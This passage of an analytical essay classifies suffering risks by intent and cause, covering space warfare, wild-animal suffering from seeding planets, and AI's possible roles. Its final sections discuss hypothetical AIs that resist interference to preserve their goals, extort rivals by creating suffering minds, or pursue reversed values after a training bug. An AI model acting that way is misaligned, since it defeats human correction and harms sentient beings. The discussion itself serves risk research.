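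The philosopher Warren Quinn would draw the line elsewhere. In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he distinguishes direct agency, in which someone harms people by deliberately involving them in a plan because their involvement serves it, from indirect agency, in which the harm doesn't come from such involvement. Harm can be direct even when it isn't useful to the person causing it. An owner who forces people to work until they collapse is using them, even if their exhaustion only slows the harvest. On this account, nearly all the suffering that slavery caused would count as direct.

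Quinn's distinction seems closer to what is wrong with slavery than asking whether the owner wanted anyone to be hungry. But it would be a poor replacement for the line between agential and incidental s-risks. Factory farming, painful experiments and digital labour all use their victims, so the distinction would put the main examples of incidental suffering in the same class as torture. Researchers would then need another distinction to separate an owner who would welcome painless workers from one who wouldn't.

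### Audiences, unnoticed victims and markets

Baumann and the 80,000 Hours profile classify the suffering in violent entertainment as incidental. That fits an audience that would be just as happy with actors, but not one that comes to see real pain. Baumann describes sadism as taking pleasure in inflicting pain, which spectators don't do. But someone who pays another person to inflict pain wants the same thing as a sadist, so it seems arbitrary to put the two in different classes. Ticket sellers may want only money, but the victims' pain is a means to it if that is what the audience is paying for.

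Agents at the other extreme don't notice their victims. Tomasik remarks that many brilliant people eat meat although they know how much suffering it causes. Their motives aren't "sufficiently engaged" by the harm, so they disregard it. The makers of Daniel's "voiceless" minds, by contrast, might not foresee the suffering at all. Strictly, unforeseen suffering falls outside the philosophers' threefold division, since the doctrine of double effect is about what people may knowingly cause. It still counts as incidental under DiGiovanni's definition. People who suspect that their software suffers and choose not to check fall between these two cases.

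Indifference on this scale can look like cruelty, especially to the victims, which may be why the 80,000 Hours profile lists it as an agential cause. Another possible reason is that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, as Joshua Knobe found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a driver who steers a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. If the driver does this to save five people, the worker's death may seem like a side effect, but if the driver does it to save a rare wildflower, many of us would want to say that the death was intended, even though the causal structure is the same. Since hardly anyone approves of astronomical suffering, people who classify s-risks will probably see too much intention in them.

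When many people cause suffering together, classifying it also requires deciding whose intention counts. In a market for cheap goods, customers want low prices and firms want profits. If the workers' suffering serves nobody's purpose, it is plainly incidental. A harder case is a thousand guards who each add a thousandth of the pain a prisoner feels. Each guard intends only a barely noticeable discomfort, but the prisoner is in agony. Judging intent separately for each victim, as suggested earlier, doesn't help because no single guard intends any victim's agony.

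We can sometimes tell whether suffering is intended by treating the institution as an agent. A prison code might require inmates to suffer, even though the staff who enforce it privately dislike it. If the authorities make conditions harsher whenever inmates get used to their cells, the system is aiming at suffering, whatever its employees feel. A factory farm, by contrast, wouldn't make its cages smaller because the hens had stopped minding them. Responding to reduced suffering by restoring it is a useful sign of intention in organisations, including those run by AI systems, but it doesn't show whether the suffering is wanted as a deterrent or for its own sake.

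### War between civilisations in space

Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to catastrophic wars. Settlers on different worlds would evolve apart, alter their bodies and minds, and develop cultures that others could hardly understand, so they would have little reason to trust one another. Each might arm in self-defence, others might see those arms as preparation for an attack, and an arms race could begin even though everyone wanted peace.

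No government could easily intervene in a conflict in space. The planet Gliese 581 d is about 20 light-years away, so the authorities on Earth would learn of an attack there 20 years late, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need roughly 80 more years to reach it. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would prevent war. With billions of species in space, the victims of an attack might not know who had attacked them. A civilisation that feared an attack could therefore have reason to strike first, even if it bore no malice.

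*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post by John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, traces the argument to Hobbes's three motives for violence: competition over scarce resources, diffidence (fighting for one's own safety), and glory (fighting for a reputation that will discourage others). Whether the suffering is intended depends on the motive. A civilisation that destroys its neighbours out of fear, or to take their star, intends to remove them. It may intend their deaths, but their pain does not serve its aim. A civilisation that wants a reputation for violence may prefer its victims to suffer where others can see.

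An intention to kill is not always an intention to cause suffering. The standard examples of double effect are mostly about death, so they need adapting before we apply them to s-risks. Baumann classifies large-scale warfare as an agential s-risk, partly because of what the combatants would suffer. In the wars that Torres describes, much of that suffering would be incidental. If one species doubted that another was conscious, as Torres suggests might happen, it might not recognise the suffering as a harm.

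Danaher mentions a case from Torres's paper in which some colonies want to abolish suffering by destroying every creature that can suffer. Any pain they caused would be a side effect they especially wanted to avoid.

Such a war would have to do more than kill people to be an s-risk, since a weapon that destroyed a planet instantly might cause very little suffering. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, by the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, quotes Torres as saying that civilisations would "wallow in perpetual anxiety" when they weren't fighting. Anxiety about a neighbour's defensive weapons is a side effect, while anxiety about threatened retaliation is closer to a means of deterrence. However, a threat could also deter an opponent who understood the danger but stayed calm.

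Both critics doubt these wars are likely. Danaher thinks isolated colonies that don't compete for resources would have less reason to fight, and asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. Ćirković argues that human aggression comes from natural selection and needn't persist in artificial or heavily redesigned minds. He accepts that such minds could still clash over goals and ideologies, but says anyone who expects widespread war to result has to show why.

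Danaher's objection is strong against wars over resources but weaker against pre-emptive strikes, because a weapon that can cross the distance gives people a reason to worry about distant neighbours. If Ćirković's objection is right, cruelty and tribal hatred are less likely to cause suffering in space, but the objection does less to rule out suffering that arises from bargaining or indifference.

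### Three possible repairs

One solution is to give strategic suffering its own class, as suggested earlier. But "strategic" could cover all suffering that results from a conflict, or only suffering that someone inflicts to influence another agent's choices. The first reading includes Torres's pre-emptive strikes, which remove their victims rather than persuade them. The second excludes those strikes but includes deterrent punishment and the treatment of Greta, even though there is no war. I prefer the second because it defines the class by the suffering's purpose. A new class still wouldn't settle the cases of the audience or the unnoticed victims.

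Another option is to replace the categories of intended and unintended suffering with a scale that measures what percentage of its profits an agent would give up to avoid causing the suffering. A reluctant owner of digital workers might score 2 and an indifferent one 0, while a sadist who would pay 5 percent to make the suffering worse would score −5.

A person's attitude toward causing suffering is separate from whether the suffering serves their purpose. An apologetic dentist would give something up to avoid a patient's pain, but is using it as a means. An indifferent business owner would give up nothing to avoid the workers' pain, but has no use for it. The dentist is therefore further from cruelty than the owner in attitude, but closer to it in purpose. Anyone who combined attitude and purpose into one number would have to decide how much each should count.

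The third repair is to ask whether the agent would accept a painless substitute at no cost. This adapts a traditional condition of double effect, that an agent who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this condition from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*. The condition is a rule about how to act, but we can also use it to find out what people want. A sadist would refuse the substitute, while a factory farmer who cared only about profits would have no reason to refuse it.

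Matt would also accept, so this test alone groups him with the farmer. To separate them, we can also ask whether the agent's existing plan would still work if the victims felt nothing. The farmer could still sell the meat, but Matt would have no hold over Greta. The table applies both questions to the cases above.

| Case | Would the plan work if the victims felt nothing? | Would the agent accept a painless substitute? |
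|---|---|---|
| A threat carried out for the sake of reputation | no, if rivals could tell | yes |
| Punishment as deterrence | no, if the public could tell | yes |
| Punishment as desert | no | no |
| Pain used to make workers comply | no | yes |
| Overwork and hunger under slavery | yes | yes, if the owner wants only labour |
| Entertainment for an audience that wants spectacle | yes | yes |
| Entertainment for an audience that wants real pain | no, if the audience could tell | no |
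| Victims whom nobody notices | yes | no reason to refuse |
| A market for cheap goods | yes | each participant might, but the market cannot choose |
| A pre-emptive strike in space | yes | yes |

Suffering counts as a side effect if both answers are yes, a means if only the second is yes, and an end if both are no. This gives the separate class for strategic suffering a clearer boundary, though the class would also include non-strategic uses of pain, such as the dentist's.

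The substitute test fails in some of these cases because the substitute relies on deception. A staged execution deters people only while they believe it is real, and spectators who want real pain might enjoy a convincing fake until they found out. We should ask what the spectators would accept if they knew the truth. When the suffering is meant as a threat, we have to imagine that the rivals are fooled, but rivals who can inspect the computers may never be. The test then correctly identifies the motive, but no painless substitute is available.

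Mixed motives also make the line hard to draw. An owner of enslaved people might have accepted machines for the harvest but still wanted human beings to command. If he partly valued their fear, he would have refused a substitute for it, so whether he would accept a substitute depends on what it replaces. DiGiovanni refers readers to MacAskill's discussion of how much moral attitudes and economic incentives each contributed to the abolition of slavery. The same evidence would help show how many owners wanted only labour.

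A substitute can also be painless and still do serious harm. Matt might be happy to rewrite Greta's mind so that she enjoyed obeying. That would end her suffering, which is all that matters for the classification, but few people would call it harmless.

An agent that has not noticed its victims must first learn that there is something to replace. Even then, an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer the substitute and may not bother to switch. Asking whether the agent would refuse the substitute is therefore a better test than asking whether it would accept it.

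A substitute that costs nothing overall may still be expensive for the first firm to adopt it. Suppose ten firms could switch together to painless digital workers without losing money, but any firm that switched alone would lose customers because its software would no longer work with the others'. Even if every owner wanted to switch, the suffering could continue while each waited for the rest. The suffering is incidental, and the firms could end it by agreeing to switch on the same day.

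## Natural suffering risks and the spread of wild animals into space

Unlike the earlier hard cases, a natural s-risk involves suffering with no agent behind it. Writers usually illustrate this class with Earth's wild animals, which suffer mostly from hunger, disease, injury and predators. These animals are a good model because they are the only evidence of what evolution produces when nobody interferes. They also far outnumber humans and farmed animals.

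### Why most animals die young

The argument that nature contains a great deal of suffering starts with reproduction. Many species have huge numbers of young and give them little care, a strategy called r-selection. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, reports that a trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a breeding season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000. In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed. If a pair of bullfrogs bred for only one season, then on average all but two of their 6,000 or more young would die before breeding.

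Most of the rest starve, fall ill or get eaten. The philosopher Oscar Horta, whose 2010 paper Sivula quotes, concludes that most animals never reach adulthood and that in most cases "their lives contain little more than suffering". Tomasik argues similarly in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*.

Early death implies a life of suffering only under two more assumptions. The first is that the young are sentient when they die, and many aren't. But if 9,000 out of 10,000 bullfrog eggs die before they can feel anything, 998 sentient young still die for every two that breed. The second is that the suffering of dying outweighs whatever the animal felt before. If a tadpole lives for a week and spends its last hour in distress, that hour is 1/168 of its life, and nobody knows whether it spent the other 167 hours afraid, content or feeling hardly anything.

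In his 1995 paper *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used evolutionary theory to conclude that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the model. The corrected model no longer supported that conclusion, and either suffering or enjoyment could predominate.

A toy model shows how that can happen. It assumes that feelings guide behaviour, so natural selection favours a wide gap between the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds and the suffering of one that fails. It also assumes that a strong feeling uses energy whenever an animal has it. When failure is common, intense suffering would use a lot of energy, so selection favours mild suffering in the many animals that fail and strong enjoyment in the few that succeed. If n animals fail for each one that succeeds, and the energy a feeling uses rises with the kth power of its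 strength, the ratio of total suffering to total enjoyment is n^((k − 2)/(k − 1)). The death rate alone therefore doesn't determine which total is larger. With 999 failures for each success, the totals are equal if k is 2. If k is 3, there is about 32 times as much suffering as enjoyment, and if k is 1.5, there is 999 times as much enjoyment as suffering.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper from 2025, gives a reason to expect animals' suffering to outweigh their pleasure. It cites evidence that punishments guide behaviour more effectively than rewards, and also notes that an animal that misses a reward may feel frustrated, while one that avoids a punishment gets little pleasure from doing so. The second point is stronger, because if punishment is so effective, a small amount of it might be enough to guide behaviour.

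The draft names Gregory Mikkelson, and Heather Browning and Walter Veit, among writers whose work gives some support to the idea that nature contains more pleasure than suffering, but it describes their arguments as weak. Part of the disagreement is about how much pleasure it takes to outweigh suffering, such as whether a fish's pleasure in eating makes up for the early deaths of most of her siblings.

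Most definitions of an s-risk count total suffering without subtracting happiness, so this dispute hardly affects whether filling a galaxy with wild animals would qualify as one. But anyone deciding whether to do so would need to know the balance of happiness and suffering.

### What belongs to the natural class

In a natural s-risk, suffering on an astronomical scale arises from processes that no agent started. Whether a risk counts as natural depends on how the animals came to be there, not on what hurts them. Suffering from predation on distant planets would count as natural if the animals evolved there, but not if settlers brought their ancestors.

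| Case | Did an agent set it going? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Animals that already live on distant planets | no | natural |
| Life that spreads between planets on rocks or comets | no | natural |
| Microbes that reach a planet on a badly cleaned spacecraft | yes, by accident | incidental |
| Animals on a planet that settlers have terraformed | yes | incidental |
| Animals that evolve from microbes sent to seed a lifeless planet | yes | incidental |

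The victims in the first row need not be animals. DiGiovanni includes any beings that lack the advanced technology to produce plenty of food and medicine, so a drought that starved a people with stone tools on another planet would also cause natural suffering.

The second row describes natural panspermia. An impact knocks rocks off a planet with life, and microbes inside them survive the journey and the landing on another. Universe Today's *We Could Spread Life to the Milky Way With Comets* also calls this "accidental" panspermia, which is a little misleading because people could spread life by accident too. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, and engineers clean and sterilise spacecraft for this reason. If they failed, and animals eventually evolved from the stray microbes, their suffering would be a side effect of space exploration.

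Terraforming means altering a planet so that organisms from Earth can live there. Baumann and DiGiovanni classify the resulting animal suffering as incidental. The same classification applies to suffering in the virtual worlds that Tomasik discusses in an essay on space colonisation, if programmers fill them with sentient wild animals.

Directed panspermia means sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that complex life will evolve there. Any animal suffering that followed would be the result of the senders' actions, because the planet would have stayed sterile without the probe. Directed panspermia is therefore not a natural s-risk, even though the harm would arise through natural selection, perhaps billions of years after the senders had died out.

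Natural and incidental suffering can occur on the same planet. Sivula warns that organisms from Earth might infect native life or compete with it, as rabbits and foxes have done in Australia. If the native animals were sentient, the suffering they already experienced would be natural, and the harm from the newcomers would be incidental. The people sending the organisms might not know that native life existed. *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia*, an article on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams, reports that McKay, Davies and Worden warn that life on a target planet might be too scarce to notice, or might leave chemical traces that nobody recognises.

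People who spread wildlife because they love wild nature are harder to classify. DiGiovanni expects the incentives to create biological life in the far future to be fairly weak, except for agents who value undisturbed nature for its own sake. Such people might refuse a painless ecosystem designed by engineers, and they would then look like sadists under the test of whether someone would accept a painless substitute. But they would be objecting to the engineering, and might be delighted with a wild planet where no animal happened to feel pain. If so, the suffering is a side effect. It would be part of their aim only if they valued the struggle itself and thought it worthless unless the animals felt it.

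### How long a living planet lasts

Spreading wildlife to just one other planet could be enough to create an s-risk, though most discussions of wildlife in space imagine many planets. Sivula says that Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years. If animals on Earth have suffered at the present rate for 500 million years, as assumed before, continuing at that rate would add between two and seven times all the suffering so far. Under a threshold of ten times past suffering, wild-animal suffering confined to Earth would therefore not be an s-risk, even if it continued until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

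A planet around a new star like the Sun might support life for six billion years. If animals took four billion years to evolve there, roughly as on Earth, they would have two billion left, enough for four times Earth's past suffering. According to Centauri Dreams, the ethicist Asher Soryl and the futurist Anders Sandberg suggest in *To Seed or Not to Seed* (2025) that genetically engineered microbes might evolve about a thousand times faster. Animals would then appear after four million years, and the planet could produce about twelve times Earth's past suffering.

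Some red dwarf stars shine for trillions of years. If animals on a planet orbiting one suffered at Earth's rate for one trillion years, the total would be 2,000 times the animal suffering on Earth so far. One successful mission to such a planet could therefore cause enough suffering to count as an s-risk under the absolute threshold.

### The argument over seeding planets

Seeding a planet may not be very difficult. Sivula describes probes that use laser-driven light sails to reach high speed and magnetic or electric sails to slow down on arrival. Soryl and Sandberg think one kilogram of freeze-dried bacterial spores would be enough. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects small countries and wealthy individuals to be able to afford such missions very soon. If he is right, one enthusiast could seed a planet even if everyone else had decided against it.

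The argument for seeding, as Sivula sets it out, has four premises:

1. Life on Earth will end within a few billion years, but life in another solar system could last far longer.
2. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it doesn't.
3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. Humanity, the only species on Earth able to send life elsewhere, may not survive for long.

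He concludes that humanity has a duty to spread life unless some stronger consideration counts against it.

He adds an argument from moral uncertainty. Someone might believe that more life is always better, that extra life has diminishing value, or that extra life makes no difference. Seeding is good on the first two views and only wastes resources on the third, so a person unsure which view is right should favour it. The argument works only if we leave out the view that a living planet can be worse than a dead one. Suppose seeding is worth 100, 10 and −1 on the three views, which are equally likely. The average is about 36. If a fourth view values seeding at −200, a 16 percent probability for that view is enough to make the average negative.

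Sivula takes that possibility seriously. He considers the risk of suffering a harder problem than the risk to native life, because better technology might solve the latter, and he recommends against seeding until researchers know more. In *Essays in space ethics*, Sivula (2025) again argues for caution because seeding could turn out extremely good or extremely bad.

The philosopher Gary O'Brien goes further in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021). He notes that the people who send a mission would probably never see its results, so its justification can't rely on human well-being. He argues that if sentient animals evolve, we have strong reasons to expect the mission's value to be negative, because the features of natural selection that make suffering common on Earth would also operate on the new planet. The 2025 draft identifies these features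 as scarcity and antagonism.

O'Brien also compares seeding a planet with having a child. He argues that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, including, according to the draft, a duty to give them a reasonable chance of flourishing. People who send a probe across interstellar space can't look after the beings that result. This argument doesn't depend on adding up good and bad, so it would still hold if research showed that wild animals enjoy slightly more than they suffer, just as parents may not abandon one child because its siblings will be happy. But it doesn't rule out a mission that could protect the animals, perhaps with machines that travelled alongside the microbes.

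Marko Kovic's 2021 paper *Risks of space colonization* mentions the danger more briefly. The draft quotes his argument that wildlife suffering "has not really improved at all" in Earth's history, so astronomical wildlife suffering would probably be a constant source of disvalue. The inference is rather weak, because for nearly all of that history no one existed who could have improved it. The draft also quotes the philosopher Catia Faria, whose claim is more careful. She predicts at least as much suffering on a terraformed planet as on Earth "in a world indifferent to wild animal suffering".

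People who want life to spread argue, among other things, that anyone who refuses to create wild animals because their lives are so bad should also want to wipe out the ones on Earth. The draft calls this the logger argument and answers that we can condemn people for conceiving a child they intend to abandon and still not want to kill orphans.

A Centauri Dreams article points out that life always involves suffering and that we choose life for ourselves anyway. But the people who say this are adults who have survived. A tadpole that starves in its first week never gets to choose, and most animals on a seeded planet would be more like the tadpole.

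Another reply appeals to values other than welfare. Owe (2023), in *Greening the Universe*, rejects the idea that the best future in space maximises only intelligence and pleasure, and values the whole changing system of life on Earth. Someone with this view could accept every claim about suffering and still favour seeding. The draft objects that it is presumptuous to create an animal that will suffer for the sake of something it will never experience. This objection will persuade people who think value depends only on how lives feel, but Owe rejects that view from the start.

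Soryl and Sandberg propose a moratorium on planet-seeding technology until there is a way to use it without risking astronomical suffering. According to Sandberg, one leans towards the view that life is valuable in itself and the other towards the view that only well-being matters, so their agreement on waiting is some evidence for it. They calculate that the expansion of the universe puts three more galaxies out of reach each year, with about a billion potentially habitable planets. If a billion galaxies are still within reach, a century's delay would lose only three in ten million of them. Seeding a planet, by contrast, might be impossible to undo, so even keen supporters have a good reason to wait.

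### Suffering that has already begun

If animals are already suffering on distant planets, it seems odd to call their suffering a risk. Baumann answers that the risk is that we will fail to do what we could about it. This explains the term for planets that people might reach, but not for the suffering beyond our reach that he also calls an s-risk, because we could do nothing about that suffering.

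Bostrom's use of "risk" is relative to what people know, which fills part of the gap. Until someone finds out whether distant planets contain suffering animals, there is a risk that they do. Suffering that we knew about and could never affect would not be a risk in either sense, and would more plainly be called a tragedy.

Baumann's answer also affects how we measure the size of a natural s-risk. Suppose that wild animals within reach will suffer 1,000 units if nobody helps them and 400 units if people help as much as possible. If there is a 75 percent chance that nobody helps and a 25 percent chance that people help as much as possible, expected suffering is 0.75 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 400 = 850 units. But people can prevent at most 600 units, so the expected loss from a failure to help is 0.75 × 600 = 450 units. Comparing the 850 units with the expected suffering from a risk that people could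 eliminate entirely would be misleading.

### Refusing to help

DiGiovanni defines a natural s-risk as one that "occurs without the intervention of agents", but his summary says that natural s-risks could result from future civilisations failing to prioritise reducing suffering. He lists three possible reasons. Future agents might not care about the animals. They might care somewhat but put other goals first, such as building their own societies or leaving nature undisturbed. Or they might fear that any intervention would accidentally make things worse.

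He expects the third reason to weaken as forecasting improves. The first is harder to predict. People may feel no responsibility for suffering they didn't cause, however powerful they become. But if they disregard wild animals mainly because they can't help them, their concern should grow with their ability to help. Civilisations might still prefer to spend their resources on themselves, so he considers the second reason plausible unless agents with at least moderate concern gain enough influence.

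It seems better to classify suffering by how it began and to record separately whether anyone could stop it. If a refusal to help turned natural suffering into suffering that agents had caused, the class would depend on the state of technology. The suffering of starving animals on another planet would change from natural to incidental once someone had a ship that could reach them and refused to help.

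Some apparent refusals to intervene are actions. A passing civilisation might preserve a planet's wild animals by deflecting an asteroid that was about to sterilise the planet. All later suffering there would depend on that action, so it would be incidental. Similarly, if a government forbids interference with inhabited planets and turns back a rescue mission, it is responsible for the suffering that the rescuers would have prevented. By contrast, a government that declines to send its own mission has only failed to help.

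The distinction between actions and omissions also matters less on a seeded planet. If O'Brien is right that creators have duties to their creations, people who seed a planet and then ignore it break such a duty, much as parents do when they leave their child without food. A stranger who left the child without food may also have done wrong, but would not have broken a parent's duty.

Recording omissions separately is useful because the remedies differ. People can't prevent animals from having evolved on a distant planet, but they can influence whether their own descendants will care about those animals. DiGiovanni thinks the most robust way to reduce natural s-risks is to make future agents more willing to help, assuming they will settle space anyway. Much the same remedy applies to incidental s-risks that come from indifference.

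### How much natural suffering to expect

Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying of his three classes. He points out that nobody has observed alien life, so there is no evidence that anything like wild-animal suffering is common in the universe. He also sees little reason to expect a new natural source of astronomical suffering.

His first reason is weaker than it sounds, because current telescopes would probably miss animals on a planet around another star. Suppose animals are equally likely to be common or rare in our galaxy, and we would have had a 1 percent chance of noticing them by now if they were common. Our failure to notice any lowers the probability that they are common from 50 percent to 49.7 percent. DiGiovanni similarly says that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens does not mean there are no sentient beings on other habitable planets, of which the Milky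 Way may have billions. If there are a billion, and one in ten million has had animals for as long as Earth and with as much suffering, there has already been a hundred times as much animal suffering in the galaxy as on Earth.

Against this, Sivula notes that nobody knows how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet, and it may be extremely unlikely. Simple life could also be common while animals are rare.

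Baumann's second reason is stronger. Natural processes have had billions of years to produce suffering, so they have probably been causing whatever suffering they can for a long time. The recent change is in technology. A civilisation that seeded a million planets could create more wild-animal suffering than the galaxy contains now, which would be an incidental s-risk.

The amount of natural suffering also affects whether the hope of relieving it could justify settling space. In his reply to Torres, Ćirković observed that if humanity stayed on Earth and died out, wild animals would go on suffering there and on any other planets that have them. DiGiovanni agrees that settlers could relieve such suffering but warns that they could also cause more. Let N be the natural suffering within reach, r the share that settlers would relieve, and C the new suffering they would create. Settlement reduces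 total suffering only if rN is greater than C. If Baumann is right that N is probably small, settlers would have to keep C very low. If N is large, settlement might do much good, but only if r is reasonably high, and people have so far done very little to relieve wild animal suffering on Earth.

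## Sorting by the role of artificial intelligence

Settlers who wanted to relieve the suffering of wild animals on distant planets would probably need advanced AI to do it. But an AI that simulated evolution on a million planets to study it might create more suffering than the settlers relieved. Sotala and Gloor organise their paper around this contrast, discussing first the suffering that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could prevent and then the suffering it could cause.

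Suffering risks can be sorted by six roles that AI might play. An AI may cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing another goal, aim to cause it, serve as a tool for cruel people, take part in a conflict, be a victim, or be used to prevent suffering. One system can have several of these roles, as when an AI fights a rival and makes its own worker programs suffer.

### Suffering as a by-product

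The AI in Daniel's earlier examples is a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It runs sentient simulations and creates worker programs that learn from pain. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel uses it to represent any powerful system whose goals are neither what people wanted nor actively evil.

Sotala and Gloor count the workers among Tomasik's suffering subroutines, and use Bostrom's term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of simulated minds. They also suggest that the workers might feel a lot of pain and little pleasure, drawing on a theory the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed in 1998. In her theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape from something feared, while positive emotions encourage play, which builds resources such as skills and relationships. A superintelligence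 that wanted obedient workers could use the specific responses, but might not want workers to build up resources of their own.

This argument is speculative because it applies a hypothesis about human emotions to software, which may be able to learn from errors without feeling anything. A worker that had to solve unfamiliar problems might also benefit from enjoying exploration. Sotala and Gloor accept that a superintelligence would value its workers' intellectual resources if those resources helped the workers do their jobs.

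An AI could act this way even if it cared about some suffering. If its makers taught it to care only about humans, it might ignore pain in every other kind of mind. A classical utilitarian AI would consider all suffering bad but might still create workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. If designing painless robots took one extra day, the delay would lose about 8.6 × 10^18 lives. An AI that took the estimate literally, and weighted happy and miserable lives equally, would create a billion billion miserable workers rather than wait.

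Sotala and Gloor also distinguish outcomes by the balance of happy and miserable lives. An "astronomical suffering outcome" requires only that some fraction of the population experiences far more suffering than Earth's whole history has contained. In a "net suffering outcome", miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, and in a "pan-generational" one, they outnumber them among all lives that ever exist. A superintelligence with 10^18 miserable workers and 10^19 happy citizens would produce an astronomical outcome but not a net one. If it created only the workers, and no comparable number of other people ever lived, the outcome would meet all three definitions.

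### Tools, rivals and victims

A cruel ruler today needs guards, who may refuse to obey, and the victims eventually die. AI could remove both limits. DiGiovanni points out that the work of AI systems is much easier to scale up than human labour, for example by copying code. Sotala and Gloor add that advanced technology could keep prisoners alive indefinitely, or heal a slave's injuries so the owner could inflict them again.

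They also imagine online games with sentient characters. Players of ordinary computer games often kill thousands of opponents, so a billion players could kill a trillion sentient characters. Many players might never suspect that the characters felt anything, so people can use AI to cause suffering through carelessness as well as cruelty.

AI systems with different goals might also fight one another. DiGiovanni argues that if superhuman AIs act as rational players in a game, the well-studied causes of war between rational human opponents would apply to them too. Two states may both prefer a settlement to a war and still fight because neither can trust the other's promises. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, although AIs that could inspect each other's code might find it easier to trust each other. In Sotala and Gloor's example of extortion, a superintelligence creates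 suffering minds to put pressure on a rival that cares about suffering. The tactic would be useless against a paperclip maximiser. (Whether suffering from threats counts as intended was one of the earlier hard cases.)

An AI can be a victim only if it can suffer, which is still an open question. If it can, attempts to make it safe could harm it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company called OpenMind that has an emulated human brain, Emma. OpenMind could monitor Emma and keep her out of states that correspond to pain in humans. But the company has an incentive to prevent her from appearing to suffer, whether or not she does. It could do that easily by stopping her from complaining, which would make her one of Daniel's "voiceless" minds.

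The same paper quotes a thought experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza about Sun Probe, a conscious machine designed to want a suicide mission. Sun Probe believes it chose the mission freely and takes immense pleasure in completing it. Many people would say its makers wronged it, but a trillion such machines would not be an s-risk because none of them suffers.

### AI as a means of prevention

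A superintelligence could prevent some s-risks that would otherwise arise from competition. Bostrom points out that in an economy of uploaded workers, anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. Firms that kept their workers happy would then go out of business, even if no owner wanted anyone to suffer. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploaded workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument works only if what is good for productivity happens to be good for the workers.

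A superintelligence could ban miserable workforces if it became a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order. No firm could then gain an advantage by breaking the rule. A world government could do the same, but Sotala and Gloor think one is unlikely to form soon.

Such a drastic remedy may be unnecessary. Ben West, whom they cite, argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms, for example, could disappear if growing meat from cells became more efficient. But West accepts that more efficient methods could also cause suffering, as they would in Bostrom's economy of anxious workers.

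Carl Shulman argues for optimism by considering computers built to produce as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible per unit of energy. If both kinds are equally efficient, even a weak preference for pleasure would give the world more pleasure than suffering. This is a reason to doubt that suffering will outweigh pleasure, but not a reason to doubt that an s-risk will occur. A civilisation that spent 51 percent of its energy on pleasure and 49 percent on suffering would produce more pleasure than suffering, but would still have an immense number of victims.

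The main problem with relying on a singleton is that its mistakes could be permanent. DiGiovanni explains that an AI judges every plan by its current goals, so it has a strong reason to ensure that its successors share them. Sotala and Gloor suggest a simpler "fallback goal" that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests. They warn that if there were several superintelligences and one had the fallback goal of reducing suffering, the others could create suffering to force concessions from it.

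### How the roles relate to the three causes

The grid compares the six roles with Baumann's incidental, agential and natural classes. A dash means that the role can't occur in that class.

| Role of AI | Incidental | Agential | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes suffering as a by-product | A paperclip maximiser runs sentient simulations | – | – |
| Aims at suffering | – | An AI with reversed values creates miserable minds | – |
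| Tool | A company uses AI to run larger factory farms | A dictator uses AI to torture uploads | – |
| Party to conflict | Rival AIs run painful simulations to predict each other | An AI carries out a threat against its rival | – |
| Victim | Engineers don't notice that their programs suffer | A sadist keeps uploads to hurt them | – |
| Means of prevention | An AI designs workers that feel no pain | An AI stops a dictator or settles a conflict | An AI rescues animals on other planets |

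By definition, an AI that causes suffering as a by-product belongs to the incidental class, and one that aims at suffering belongs to the agential class. The other roles occur in at least two classes, so knowing that an AI is a victim, for example, doesn't tell us whether anyone meant to hurt it. AI can only be a means of prevention in the natural class. An AI that pursues goals is an agent, and people are responsible for what a simpler program does, so any suffering that either causes isn't natural.

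### How a near miss happens

Even if nobody wants to build an AI that aims at suffering, engineers could do so by mistake, through a near miss. On DiGiovanni's account, this could happen in four steps:

1. An AI could have any of a vast range of goals, most of which have nothing to do with suffering. If engineers fail badly at giving it good values, it will probably get one of these.
2. Engineers who want the AI to reduce suffering have to make suffering an important factor in its decisions.
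3. An error in training reverses the direction, so the AI tries to increase suffering.
4. If the AI gains enough power, it can protect this goal from interference and pursue it for a very long time.

A paperclip maximiser creates suffering only when doing so helps it make paperclips, while an AI with reversed values looks for opportunities to create suffering, much as a thermostat wired backwards turns the heating up whenever the house is too hot.

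DiGiovanni gives a small example from a 2019 paper by researchers at OpenAI. They meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug reversed a sign, and the model learned to produce such text. This shows that a reversed sign can occur in a real training run. It is weak evidence about the danger from more capable systems, because the result was only bad text.

A contributor to an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, objects that the model, GPT-2, was far from perfect and that its output was nowhere near as bad as possible. The contributor argues that reversing the reward of a future model that writes programs would make it produce mostly harmless garbage.

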